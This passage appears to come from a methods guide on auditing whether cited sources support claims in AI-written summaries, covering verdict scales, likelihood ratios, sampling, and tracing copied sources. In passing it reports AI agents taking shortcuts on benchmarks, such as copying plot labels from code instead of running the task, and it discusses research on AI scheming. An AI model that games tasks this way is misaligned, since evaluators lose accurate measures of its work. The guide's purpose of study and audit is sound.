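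Most of the missing support was in the guidelines. When another model searched the sections that Claude had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. That model's task was to find support, so it may have overcounted, but the size of the increase suggests that the quotations were often too short or incomplete. A checker who copies out one sentence and judges the claim by it can miss support in the same way. The checker should match each part of the claim with quoted words, and search the source again for any unmatched part before deciding that the claim is only partially supported.

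### Sources that support a claim only together

The main drawback of reading each source separately is that a checker can reject a claim that two sources establish together. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) gives an example from a set of logic problems. One premise is that a monitor called LG34 is in a lab, and another is that all monitors in the lab cost less than their original price. Both premises are needed to show that LG34 costs less than its original price.

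Ansari and Liza studied human-written proofs for such problems, in which each step cites the premises it relies on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program checked whether each one followed from its cited premises taken together. Of the 1,305 steps the program could check, 230 did not follow. Ansari and Liza then gave the program all the premises in the problem, including those the step hadn't cited, and 191 of the 230 followed. They examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to errors in human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to mistakes in the dataset.

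Of the failed steps, 83% were valid conclusions with incomplete citations. In one, the writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had sat in both, but not the premise needed to show that he was a German politician. The percentage won't apply to AI-written summaries, because a logic problem supplies every premise needed for its conclusion and a summary's sources may not. But the study shows why a failed citation is weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

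The remedy is a second pass. For each claim that has several citations but no full support from any one source, a checker reads all of those sources together and decides whether they establish the claim jointly. Left unrestricted, this pass could revive weak citations, because a checker with several related documents can usually construct some path to the claim. A few rules prevent that:

- **Use only the sources cited for the claim.** Wu and colleagues don't let the extra sources from their truth check improve the verdict on the original citation.
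- **Don't supply a missing step.** A trial report and a survey of clinics, for example, don't together show that clinics adopted the drug because of the trial.
- **Name each source's contribution.** The checker quotes the words that each source adds, and the quotations go through the same string search.
- **Remove each source in turn.** If the remaining sources still establish the claim, the removed one wasn't necessary. A history of the monitor's manufacturer, cited as a third source for LG34's price, would drop out here.
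- **Keep the separate verdicts.** The joint result goes in its own column as "jointly supported", so a source that was silent by itself remains marked as silent. If one source contradicts the claim, that verdict also stays visible.

When a summary compares numbers from different sources, the reader also needs to check that the numbers are comparable. For example, one report may give the yearly cost of a new drug and another the yearly cost of an older one. These figures show which drug is cheaper only if they are for the same year, dose and country.

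Rereading the cited sources would not have supplied the missing premises for the 191 steps in Ansari and Liza's study, because those steps did not cite them. When a claim still fails after a second reading, an auditor can check the sources cited elsewhere in the summary, as Ansari and Liza did with the full set of premises. If one of those sources contains the missing fact, the claim still fails, but the auditor can label the problem "incomplete citation" so that the writer can add the reference and keep the claim.

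## Deciding whether a source supports a claim or merely does not contradict it

After finding the words in the source that bear on a claim, the checker decides whether they support it. Checkers can easily make the mistake of passing a claim because nothing in the source conflicts with it. For example, an article about the price of a drug does not contradict the claim that most clinics use the drug, but it does not support the claim either.

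### The "According to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that requires no training in logic. The checker puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence. Formally, a claim *s* made at time *t* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The definition includes the time because a claim such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be false one year and true the next.

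A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. It is fair to say "According to this passage, George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out," although the passage doesn't mention his age.

Adding a small detail to a claim can mean that the source no longer supports it. For example, an encyclopedia passage that gives only 1904 as the year the New York subway opened does not support the claim that it opened in late 1904. The claim is true, since the subway opened in October, but it would be false to write "According to this passage, the subway opened in late 1904."

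Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly, without assuming anything beyond the text. A claim also failed if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed a small detail. The instructions borrow a question from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network: would the source agree with the interpretation?

The annotators had to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses the same test, also without assessing truth.

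### From entailment to four verdicts

Computational linguists study a similar problem called natural language inference. Given two texts, a person or program decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Support corresponds to entailment. "Does not contradict" covers both entailment and neutral, and most pairs of texts are neutral because they are about different things. Bohnet and colleagues use a program trained on this task to automate the "According to" test. It outputs 1 if the passage supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

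These three relations don't include partial support. If a source confirms that a trial had 212 patients but doesn't give the year, the claim "The 2024 trial had 212 patients" is neutral as a whole. Splitting the claim in two solves this case, but a claim can also slightly overstate its source in a way that splitting can't fix, such as using "most" where the source has "many". An audit therefore needs a separate verdict for partial support.

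Researchers classify how a source relates to a claim in different ways. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) grade how fully the cited sources support answers that systems submitted to a public competition. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) sort failures by type. They call a claim "extrapolatory" if the source lacks the information to settle it and "contradictory" if the two conflict. Together with support, these make three categories, which other studies give names such as "supported", "insufficient" and "contradicted". *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) adds a fourth label for irrelevant sources. The table shows roughly how these labels correspond to the four verdicts.

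| Verdict | Rashkin and colleagues | Thakur and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | fully attributable | full support | attributable | supportive | fully supported |
| Partial support | not fully attributable | partial support | extrapolatory | insufficient | partially supported |
| Silent | not fully attributable | no support | extrapolatory | insufficient or irrelevant | not supported |
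| Contradicts | not fully attributable | no label | contradictory | contradictory | contradicted |

The choice of labels can hide a conflict. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a chatbot claims that six basketball players each won the All-Star Game's most valuable player award four times. According to the source, two of them won it four times and the rest won it three times. On Thakur and colleagues' scale, this claim would probably count as partial support, which earns half a point. Zhang and colleagues would label it "contradicted", because in their study of clinical answers, a conflict on one point outweighs support for the others. Their rule is better for an audit because the source shows that part of the claim is wrong, while "partial support" suggests only that the source doesn't cover part of it.

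Some studies merge labels. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) combines Yue and colleagues' "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" into "not attributable". The merged label is enough to calculate how many citations are sound, but it doesn't show whether a source contradicts a claim or just lacks the information to support it. An auditor who records all four verdicts keeps that distinction and can still merge them later.

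*ClaimVer* (2024) gives partial credit to claims that are relevant but unsupported. It compares each claim with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and awards 2 points if the graph supports the claim and −1 if the graph contradicts it. If the graph does neither, the claim gets 1 point when the graph contains related facts and 0 when it doesn't. A text could therefore get half the maximum score even if the graph supported none of its claims.

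### Why silence passes for support

A source on the same topic as a claim usually shares its vocabulary, and a checker can mistake that overlap for support. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly similarity identifies evidence. They used a program called E5 to pick the sentences closest in meaning to a question and its answer. One of their test collections, HotpotQA, deliberately includes closely related articles that don't help answer the question. Only 12.4% of the sentences E5 picked from it were part of the real evidence, compared with 4.8% of random picks. When the researchers asked Llama 70B, a language model, to identify the supporting sentences, 87.6% of its picks were correct, although it found slightly less of the evidence overall.

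Thakur and colleagues give an example in which a human judge seems to have treated a lack of contradiction as support. A chatbot wrote that an age difference contributed to the singer Taylor Swift's breakup with the actor Jake Gyllenhaal, and that her relationships with people closer to her age, such as Joe Jonas, had fewer such problems. The cited passage, as printed in the paper, says Gyllenhaal "could feel the age difference" but doesn't mention Jonas. The human judge rated the claim as fully supported, while GPT-4o, the language model in the comparison, rated it as partially supported.

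A checker can also accept a detail that the source doesn't support because they already know it to be true. One of Rashkin and colleagues' examples is the claim that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The cited passage, about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical but not the year. A checker who knows that *Carousel* opened in 1945 may not notice that the year is missing. The risk is greater with language models, which have some knowledge of almost every topic. When Yue and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong verdicts in 2023, they suspected that it had sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the source.

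Instructions to judges can also lead them to mistake a lack of contradiction for support. Thakur and colleagues define full support to mean that all the information in the sentence is "factually consistent with and supported by" the passage. A hurried judge may check only for consistency, and a source that doesn't mention the claim would pass. The same instructions define "no support" as a passage that is "completely irrelevant". A passage on the right topic that confirms nothing doesn't fit that definition, so a judge may label it partial support. The prompt they gave GPT-4o is clearer because it uses the "According to" test and defines "no support" as a citation that doesn't support any part of the statement.

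### Would the source read the same if the claim were false?

A second test helps to identify sources that don't address the claim. The checker imagines that the claim is false and asks whether the source would then be any different. An article about a drug's chemistry would read the same whether most clinics used the drug or hardly any did, so it can't support a claim about how many clinics use it.

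Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

P(text | claim) / P(text | not claim)

The ratio is the probability that the source would contain this text if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before reading by this ratio gives the odds after reading. For the chemistry article, the two probabilities are about equal, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. For a trial report that lists 212 patients, the ratio is very large, because a careful author would hardly ever write 212 if the number were 150.

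To judge support separately from truth, the checker has to assume that the source's author was careful, meaning that the author knew the facts and reported them honestly. Without that assumption, the Eastmere council's press release about street lamps would not count as support for a claim it states, because the press office would have printed the same figure even if it were false.

A likelihood ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that a source supports a claim. Suppose a summary claims that most clinics use a drug and cites an article reporting that the manufacturer has doubled production. If the chance of this increase is 40% when most clinics use the drug and 10% when they don't, the ratio is 4, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 80%. The article is evidence for the claim, but "According to this article, most clinics use the drug" would misreport it. A claim must pass this "According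 to" test to count as fully supported. The ratio is useful mainly for rejecting sources that don't change the claim's probability.

The result also depends on how the checker imagines the claim being false. Suppose the claim is that the subway opened in late 1904, and the passage gives only the year 1904. The passage rules out an opening in 1910, but it would read the same if the subway had opened in March 1904. The checker should therefore change one detail of the claim at a time. In this example, the ratio is high for the year and about 1 for "late".

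An omission is informative when the source would be expected to mention the matter. Suppose the claim is that no patient in a trial suffered liver damage, and the trial report's table of side effects doesn't list any. If such a table would include liver damage 95% of the time when it occurred, the chance of finding no entry is 5% if the claim is false and about 100% if it is true, so the omission is about 20 times as likely if the claim is true. A short newspaper article might mention liver damage only 20% of the time, so its omission would be only about 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true, which is close to no evidence.

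If a summary claims there was no liver damage and the source's table of adverse events doesn't list any, the checker can look at whether the table is presented as complete. If its heading is "All adverse events", the missing entry amounts to a statement that there was no liver damage. The source then fully supports the claim, and it would contradict a claim that three patients had liver damage. If nothing indicates that the table is complete, the verdict is "silent", with a note that the source would probably have mentioned liver damage if there had been any.

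### Verdicts on the trial sentence

The invented sentence about the drug trial is: "The 2024 trial in 212 patients cut relapse by a third, so most clinics now use the drug [3][4]." Suppose source 3 is the trial report. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 212 patients to the drug or a placebo, and 30% of those on the drug relapsed, compared with 45% of those on the placebo. Source 4 is a newsletter article whose only relevant sentence is "Several clinics have begun to offer the drug."

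| Claim | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The trial took place in 2024. | full support | silent |
| The trial had 212 patients. | full support | silent |
| In the trial, the drug cut relapse by a third. | full support | silent |
| Most clinics now use the drug. | silent | partial support |
| Most clinics use the drug because of the trial's result. | silent | silent |

The trial report doesn't state the figure "a third", but it follows from two numbers in the report: (45 − 30) / 45 = 1/3. The random assignment justifies the word "cut", because it makes the drug the likely reason for the difference between the groups. If the summary had claimed a fall of 33 percentage points, the verdict would be "contradicts", since the fall was 15 points.

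The summary says that most clinics use the drug and cites source 4, which says that several clinics have begun to offer it. Source 4 supports only the weaker claim that some clinics offer the drug. Its wording is slight evidence against "most" (a likelihood ratio just below 1), because a writer who knew that most clinics used the drug would probably not have written that several had begun to offer it. But the source doesn't contradict the claim, since several clinics could have started recently while many others had used the drug for longer.

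Neither source supports the "so". The newsletter doesn't give the clinics' reasons, so reading the two sources together doesn't help either.

None of the ten verdicts is "contradicts", so a checker who looked only for conflicts would have passed the whole sentence. The sources do support this version: "In the 2024 trial of 212 patients, the drug cut relapse by a third [3], and several clinics have begun to offer it [4]."

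### What a rulebook has to settle

Two careful checkers can apply the same tests to the same claim and source and disagree, because the tests don't specify how much a reader may infer. An audit therefore needs written rules if it has more than one checker. It also needs them if it uses a language model, because the prompt has to tell the model which rules to apply.

The choice of which inferences to allow can affect a large share of the claims. Eswaran and colleagues tested language models on questions about cryptocurrency and compared the models' claims with all the material the models had retrieved. Depending on the model, 62–75% of the claims were stated directly in the material, and another 23–33% followed from it by simple reasoning or by combining figures. A checker who accepted only direct statements would reject that second group.

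Arithmetic is the easiest inference to allow, as long as every number comes from the source and the checker writes down the calculation. But a calculation can also depend on facts the source doesn't state. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the theatrical versions.

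Partial names can also make it unclear whether a source supports a claim. In another case, a chatbot wrote that Ann Veneman had received an award in 2009, but the cited passage called its subject only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators rejected the claim because the passage could have been about someone else. A checker who has the whole document can usually identify the person from the title or opening paragraph. A workable rule for background knowledge is to allow what nearly every reader of the summary would know and to record anything more specialized as a missing step.

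A checker can accept a number if the source's figure rounds to it, or if the claim marks it as approximate and the difference wouldn't mislead a reader. Eswaran and colleagues tell their checking model to be lenient about rounding, and accept "19.7%" for 19.683% and "~$1B" for $950 million. In Yue and colleagues' test set, a chatbot gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, but the source gave $132,147. The annotators labeled the claim contradictory, while GPT-4 accepted it as "very close". The annotators' label is compatible with accepting "~$1B", even though the salary is off by less than 0.2% and the billion by about 5%. The "~" marks the billion as approximate, whereas $131,930 looks exact and isn't a rounded form of $132,147.

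Eswaran and colleagues also accept "reasonable interpretations", a standard that is harder to apply consistently. Checkers might disagree about whether "several clinics have begun to offer the drug" can reasonably be read as a sign of wide adoption. A rulebook that includes a phrase like this needs examples of interpretations that pass and fail.

**Overstatement and added points.** Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to decide first whether the quotation makes the claim's point at all. If it doesn't, the claim has an "unsupported addition". If it does and the claim goes further, the claim is an overstatement, of which they distinguish three kinds:

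- Strength inflation makes a statement firmer, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".
- Scope inflation extends a statement about one group to a wider one.
- A causal upgrade turns an association into a cause.

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults with diabetes. Claiming that the guideline recommends it for all adults is scope inflation, because this drops the diabetes condition. Claiming that the guideline recommends it for adults with kidney disease is an addition, because the guideline does not mention that group. In the trial sentence, "most" is closest to scope inflation and "so" is an addition.

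Distinguishing overstatements from added points is useful because they need different repairs. A writer can correct an overstatement by returning to the source's wording. An added point needs another source, and if there isn't one, the writer should remove it.

When a checker can't decide between two verdicts, Zhang and colleagues choose the one that gives the claim less credit, but only if the two are truly tied. Thakur and colleagues tell their judge to use its best judgment when unsure, without saying which verdict to favor. People then differ in how strict they are. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two of the paper's authors, most disagreements were about vague claims or sources, and the authors tended to be stricter.

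The rule for borderline cases can change the result noticeably. If 70 of 100 pairs have clear full support and 10 are toss-ups between full and partial support, the rate of full support is 70% under a strict rule and 80% under a lenient one. An auditor can show the effect of this choice by marking the toss-ups and giving both figures. If the audit is meant to find citations for a person to recheck, the strict rule is safer, because rechecking a wrongly flagged citation takes only a few minutes, while a wrongly passed one stays in the summary.

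### Strict and lenient rates in clinical answers

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the measured rate of support depends on whether partial support counts. They calculated two rates for each of the 14 language models that answered questions from medical guidelines. Both rates cover only claims that came with at least one genuine quotation. The strict rate is the share of these claims that the attached quotations fully support, and the lenient rate also includes those with partial support.

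There were 7,049 such claims across all the models. The judge, a language model called DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated 3,902 as fully supported, 3,027 as partially supported, 118 as unsupported and 2 as contradicted. The strict rate, which counts only full support, is 55%, and the lenient rate, which also counts partial support, is 98%. A checker who accepted every claim that the quotations didn't contradict would have passed 99.97%.

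The lenient rate also hides most of the differences between models. It was above 98% for 11 of the 14, while their strict rates ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Claude Opus 5 had a strict rate of 37.8% and a lenient rate of 99.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a higher strict rate (44.1%) and a lower lenient rate (83.1%). Haiku's quotations more often covered the whole claim, but also more often covered none of it.

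Of the 3,145 claims with partial or no support, 87% had an unsupported addition. Strength inflation accounted for 9%, scope inflation for 4%, and causal upgrades for 12 claims. Under the rulebook, a claim with both an addition and an overstatement counts as an overstatement, so this rule doesn't inflate the share of additions. In one typical addition, the model GLM-5.2 recommended two cholesterol drugs at specific doses and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation included both drugs and the patients who should get them, but not the doses or the percentage.

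The strict rates are low partly because Zhang and colleagues judged whole sentences. Claude Opus 5's strict rate was 59.3% for sentences of fewer than 25 words and 28.1% for those of 35 words or more, which contain more details that a quotation may not cover. If the researchers had split the sentences into separate claims, many partial verdicts would have become a mix of "full support" and "silent". Length doesn't fully explain the low rates, since GPT-5.4's rates were 81.0% and 72.1% for the same two groups.

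When the researchers changed one instruction to ask for quotations that supported every point of the claim, the quotations were longer and the strict rate rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. The original rates therefore measure how well the quotations support the claims, not how well the full guidelines do.

Even detailed rules leave room for judgment. Zhang and colleagues gave the same instructions and claims to two other language models. GPT-5 mini rated 53% of the claims fully supported, close to the original judge's 55%, but Grok 4.3 rated only 43% fully supported. Two of the researchers also labeled a sample of 70 claims without seeing the original judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of them and the other on 89%. In all 14 disagreements, the person rated the claim as better supported than the judge did. One reason may be the tie-breaking rule, which requires the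 judge to choose the lower verdict when in doubt.

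## Counting clear supporting examples instead of citations

Some claims in a summary generalize over many cases, such as "interviewees often mentioned cost [1–12]" or "the model gave up early in many transcripts [3, 8, 15, 22]". Each cited interview or transcript covers one case, so none can fully support the claim alone. The checker has to judge what each source shows about its own case, then how far the cases together support the claim.

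The number of citations for a claim that something happens "often" depends mostly on how the writer searched, so a long list is weak evidence for the claim. Someone who reads 400 transcripts will find about 12 examples of a behavior that occurs in 3% of them, and someone who stops after finding 12 will cite the same number even if the behavior occurs in half of the transcripts. Readers can't tell these situations apart, because writers rarely cite the cases where nothing happened. Some of the 12 citations may also be wrong, so an audit counts clear supporting examples instead.

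### What makes an example clean

The checker first rewrites the general claim as a claim about one case. "The chatbot often promised refunds that company policy did not allow" becomes "In this conversation, the chatbot promised a refund that company policy did not allow." Words such as "often" and "most" drop out at this step and come back when the checker counts. A case is clean if:

1. it meets every part of the rewritten claim;
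2. it needs no charitable reading, so someone who doubted the claim would still accept it;
3. it does not repeat another case on the list.

Cited cases often support one part of a claim but not another. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents (language models that use tools such as a web browser to do tasks) on nine benchmarks and searched the records of the runs for shortcuts. They report eight cases in which an agent found the answer to a test question online. The paper describes three of them, and in two of those the agent carried on without using the answer. Those two are clear examples of agents finding answers online, but not of agents copying answers instead of doing the task.

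In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent had access to information that let it skip the intended work. In one run, the task was to execute three programs and read the labels off the resulting plot. The agent opened the plotting program and copied the labels from its code without running anything. The human grade was 3 out of 3, a clear violation that affects the result. In another run, an agent attacking a practice website used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training. The key is public, so using it could be fair, and the human grade was 1, a potential violation. A writer who wanted a second example might read this run charitably and count it, but it isn't a clear example.

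People who expect a finding are more likely to interpret cases as supporting it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this argument about research on AI "scheming", in which a system is said to pursue its own hidden goals. It compares the field with ape language research in the 1960s and 1970s, and suggests that researchers who worry about rogue AI may over-interpret what they see. It also acknowledges that many scheming studies follow good practice. An audit can reduce the risk of over-interpretation by giving the cases to a checker who has no stake in the result.

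Whether two cases count as one example or two depends on the claim. Two passages from one interview are one example if the claim is about interviewees. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a test with 40 computer security puzzles and ten runs of each. If a model refused one puzzle in all ten runs, that would be ten clear examples for a claim about runs but only one for a claim about puzzles. A summary that cited all ten runs to support "the model refused many puzzles" would be wrong, even though every citation led to a real refusal.

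### Twelve citations, five clean examples

In an invented audit, an airline has 400 transcripts of conversations between customers and its chatbot. Each transcript begins with the refund policy that applied. An AI-written summary of the transcripts claims: "The chatbot often promised refunds that the airline's policy did not allow [1–12]." A checker reads the 12 transcripts separately and reaches these verdicts:

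| Verdict | Transcripts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 5 | The chatbot promised a refund that the policy ruled out. |
| Partial support | 3 | The chatbot wrote that such a refund "should be possible", but promised nothing. |
| Silent | 3 | The customer asked about something else, or left before the chatbot answered. |
| Contradicts | 1 | The customer asked for a refund that the policy ruled out, and the chatbot refused. |

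The five fully supporting transcripts come from five different customers, so the audit has five clear examples. If the claim were weakened to say that the chatbot promised or suggested such refunds, the three partial cases would also count, making eight. But a writer who chooses the weaker claim has to use it throughout, including when counting cases in the other transcripts.

One clear example is enough to support an existence claim, which is a claim that something happened. The writer can state that the chatbot promised refunds against the policy in at least five conversations. The seven failed citations don't weaken that statement, though the writer should remove them.

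The 12 transcripts don't support the word "often". Nobody has read the other 388, and anywhere from none to all of them could be further cases. The true number could be anywhere from 5 to 393 of the 400, or about 1% to 98%. If all 12 had been clear examples, the range would have been almost the same.

**Universal claims.** The summary could not claim that the chatbot promised a refund every time a customer asked for one that the policy ruled out, because the contradicting transcript disproves it. Without that transcript, the claim would still be unproven until someone found every conversation with such a request and confirmed that the chatbot promised the refund each time.

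Universal claims can be easy to overlook. "The chatbot did this in only five conversations" is one, because it implies that the other 395 contain no cases. "No customer complained about the chatbot's tone" is another, and no single transcript could support it. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing legal answers, lists claims of absence as a case that its verdicts don't yet handle, since there may be no positive citation to check. A writer can instead describe how many transcripts someone read, how they chose them, and what they looked for.

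Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts such a search needs. If 5% of the transcripts had a problem and a human reader caught 80% of those, the reader would have a 4% chance of finding the problem in any one transcript and about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁵) of finding it in none of 75. A person who reads 75 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that the problem affects fewer than 5% of all the transcripts. That would support a claim that the problem is rare, but not that it never happens.

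### "Often" needs a denominator

To find out whether the chatbot often promised these refunds, the checker needs to know what share of the conversations include such a promise. Reading all 400 transcripts would show this, but reading a random sample of the uncited ones is faster.

The checker draws 40 of the 388 uncited transcripts and finds two clean examples, or 5%. At that rate, all 388 would contain about 19. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.4% to 16.5%, or roughly 5 to 64 transcripts. Adding the five clean examples among the citations gives about 24 in 400 conversations, with a range of roughly 10 to 69.

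The writer can now replace "often" with "in an estimated 6% of conversations (likely range 3–17%)", and readers can decide for themselves whether 6% is often.

Five of the 12 cited transcripts (42%) were clean. Applying that rate to the other 388 would predict about 162 more cases instead of 19. The rate is high because the writer picked transcripts that seemed to show the behavior. Choosing cases this way is reasonable while exploring. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at transcripts with extreme scores, error messages or suspiciously short runs, but they warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

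The same person should read the cited and the sampled transcripts, in shuffled order and without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may judge the cited ones more generously.

Lawyers use the same kind of sample when they search large document collections for a lawsuit. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes the "elusion test", in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant to see how many are relevant. In a US case described by the law firm Sidley, a sample of almost 2,400 such documents contained two relevant ones. That is only 0.08%, but the full set had about 660,000 documents, so about 530 relevant ones might have remained. The court-appointed official treated the result as a reason to consider further searches.

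ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unread documents can still overestimate the share of relevant documents that a review has found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. The airline audit has the same problem. If the checker had assumed that all 12 citations were good, the summary would seem to have found 12 of about 31 cases, or 38%. Only five were clean examples, so it found 5 of about 24, or roughly a fifth.

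**Choosing the denominator.** The chatbot could only promise a disallowed refund to a customer who asked for one. If 60 of the 400 conversations included such a request, 24 cases would be 6% of all conversations but 40% of those with a request. "The chatbot often gave in when customers asked for refunds that the policy ruled out" might then be a fair description. Both percentages are correct, so the summary has to state which group it describes.

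A causal claim needs a comparison of how often the supposed cause appears with and without the effect. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues' automated reader flagged at least one tool error in 98% of the runs that solved nothing. A summary could cite dozens of clear examples from these runs to support the claim that tool errors make agents fail. But the reader also flagged a tool error in 100% of the runs that solved at least part of a task, so the presence of an error doesn't distinguish failure from success. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the reader flagged obstacles in the computing environment in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. That difference is some evidence that the obstacles matter, though harder tasks might also have more of them. *Lessons from a Chimp* makes the lack of control conditions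 one of its main criticisms of scheming research.

### Several citations with one origin

Duplicate transcripts are fairly easy to find because they share text. Duplicates among web pages are harder to find because several sites can repeat one claim in their own words. Each page passes a citation check because it states the claim, but together they provide only one piece of evidence.

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether language models detect when several sources all trace back to one unreliable source. In their opening example, several pages give 1204 as the founding date of Veramoor, a fictional town. The pages cite one another, and the chain ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

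The full test has 100 sets of five pages about invented people, places and things. All the pages in a set lead back to one weak origin, such as a forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire. For 96 of the sets, the researchers also wrote a matching version in which independent primary records support the claim. They gave the pages to 12 models and asked each to answer a question and state how well established the answer was.

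Seven of the models presented the claim as established in 29–96% of the weak sets. The other five did so in 0–5%. They also accepted 79–100% of the well-supported versions, so they weren't cautious about everything. Among the six models that accepted weak claims most often, 79% of the mistaken answers gave agreement between sources as a reason.

A low error rate didn't always mean a model had followed the citations. In a second test, the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citation links, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two. The table shows how many of the 100 claims some models presented as established.

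| Model | One origin | Two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Claude Haiku accepted only 2 of the 100 weak claims in the first test. It evidently reacted to the unreliable tone of the original page, because it accepted most single-origin claims when that page looked respectable. Newer models may do better, but a checker shouldn't assume that a model has traced the sources just because it rejects an obviously weak one.

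An auditor can trace shared origins in four steps:

1. Follow each page's links and named sources until reaching a page that reports its own observation or cites nothing.
2. Compare publication dates, since a page can't be the origin of a claim that appeared earlier elsewhere.
3. Where there are no links, search for shared wording, unusual figures or repeated mistakes, which suggest copying.
4. Group the pages by origin, count the origins, and judge whether each one is a good source for the claim.

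Following one link is often not enough. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 14 of 33 weak claims when every page cited the origin directly, but 32 of 34 when the pages formed a chain. The sets differed in other ways too, so the arrangement may not explain the whole gap. Jiao and colleagues caution that links, dates and similar wording can each be missing or wrong. If the auditor can't tell whether two pages are independent, the record should give a range, such as "one or two origins".

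Dates are especially important when citations run in a circle. The researchers collected 20 real incidents of false or unsupported claims that spread by copying. For ten of them, archived pages show that the claim first appeared in an unsourced Wikipedia edit and that other sites repeated it later. In six of those ten, the Wikipedia article then cited pages that had repeated its own claim. Anyone who clicked such a citation would find a page that supports the article, and only the dates would show that the claim appeared in the article first. GPT-4o-mini presented seven of the ten claims as established, even when given the original unsourced edit. These incidents are hand-picked, so they don't show how common circular citation is on the web.

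The auditor should record what kind of source a claim rests on, as well as which pages cite which. GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 weak claims when given a complete list of which page cited which, but none when told what kind of source the claim rested on. A note such as "all five pages rely on one anonymous forum post" is therefore more useful to the next reader, human or model, than a diagram of citations.

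### Checking flagged cases and finding missed ones

When there are thousands of transcripts, a language model often reads them first and flags the cases that seem to show a behavior. These flags are like the summary's 12 citations. A person can read some of the flagged cases to estimate how many flags are correct, but that doesn't reveal which cases the model missed.

Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent, in which GPT-5 read the records of agents' runs and flagged those that met a written description. People then read a sample of the flagged runs for one description on each of three benchmarks. The result was the precision, meaning the share of flagged runs that really fitted the description:

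| Benchmark | What the tool flagged | Runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Breaking an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Verifying results | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

The paper's text gives SciCode as the third benchmark, but its results table lists TAU-bench. Whichever is correct, most flagged runs were real examples, which is good support for claims that such examples exist.

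The researchers measured precision rather than missed cases because false alarms are much easier to check in long, complicated transcripts. A person can judge a flag by starting with the behavior the tool reported. Finding a missed case requires reading unflagged runs without knowing where to look, and possibly many of them if the behavior is rare.

The tool's errors limit what its flags can show about frequency. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the tool flagged 67% of failed runs for breaking an instruction. If 87% of those flags were right, about 58% of failed runs did break one, plus any the tool missed. A summary could reasonably claim that more than half of failed runs broke an instruction, but not that 67% did.

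Mohl and colleagues did measure missed cases. They had people grade samples of flagged and unflagged runs, and weighted the results to represent the full collection. They tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found four kinds of flaws in benchmarks. The share of real cases that a model caught ranged from 17%, for Sonnet looking for broken tools, to 93%, for GPT-5.4 looking for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. A summary that relies on a model that catches 17% of cases could cite only clear examples and still miss five cases out of six. The percentages are uncertain because few runs had confirmed flaws and the graders could see the models' output, which may have influenced them.

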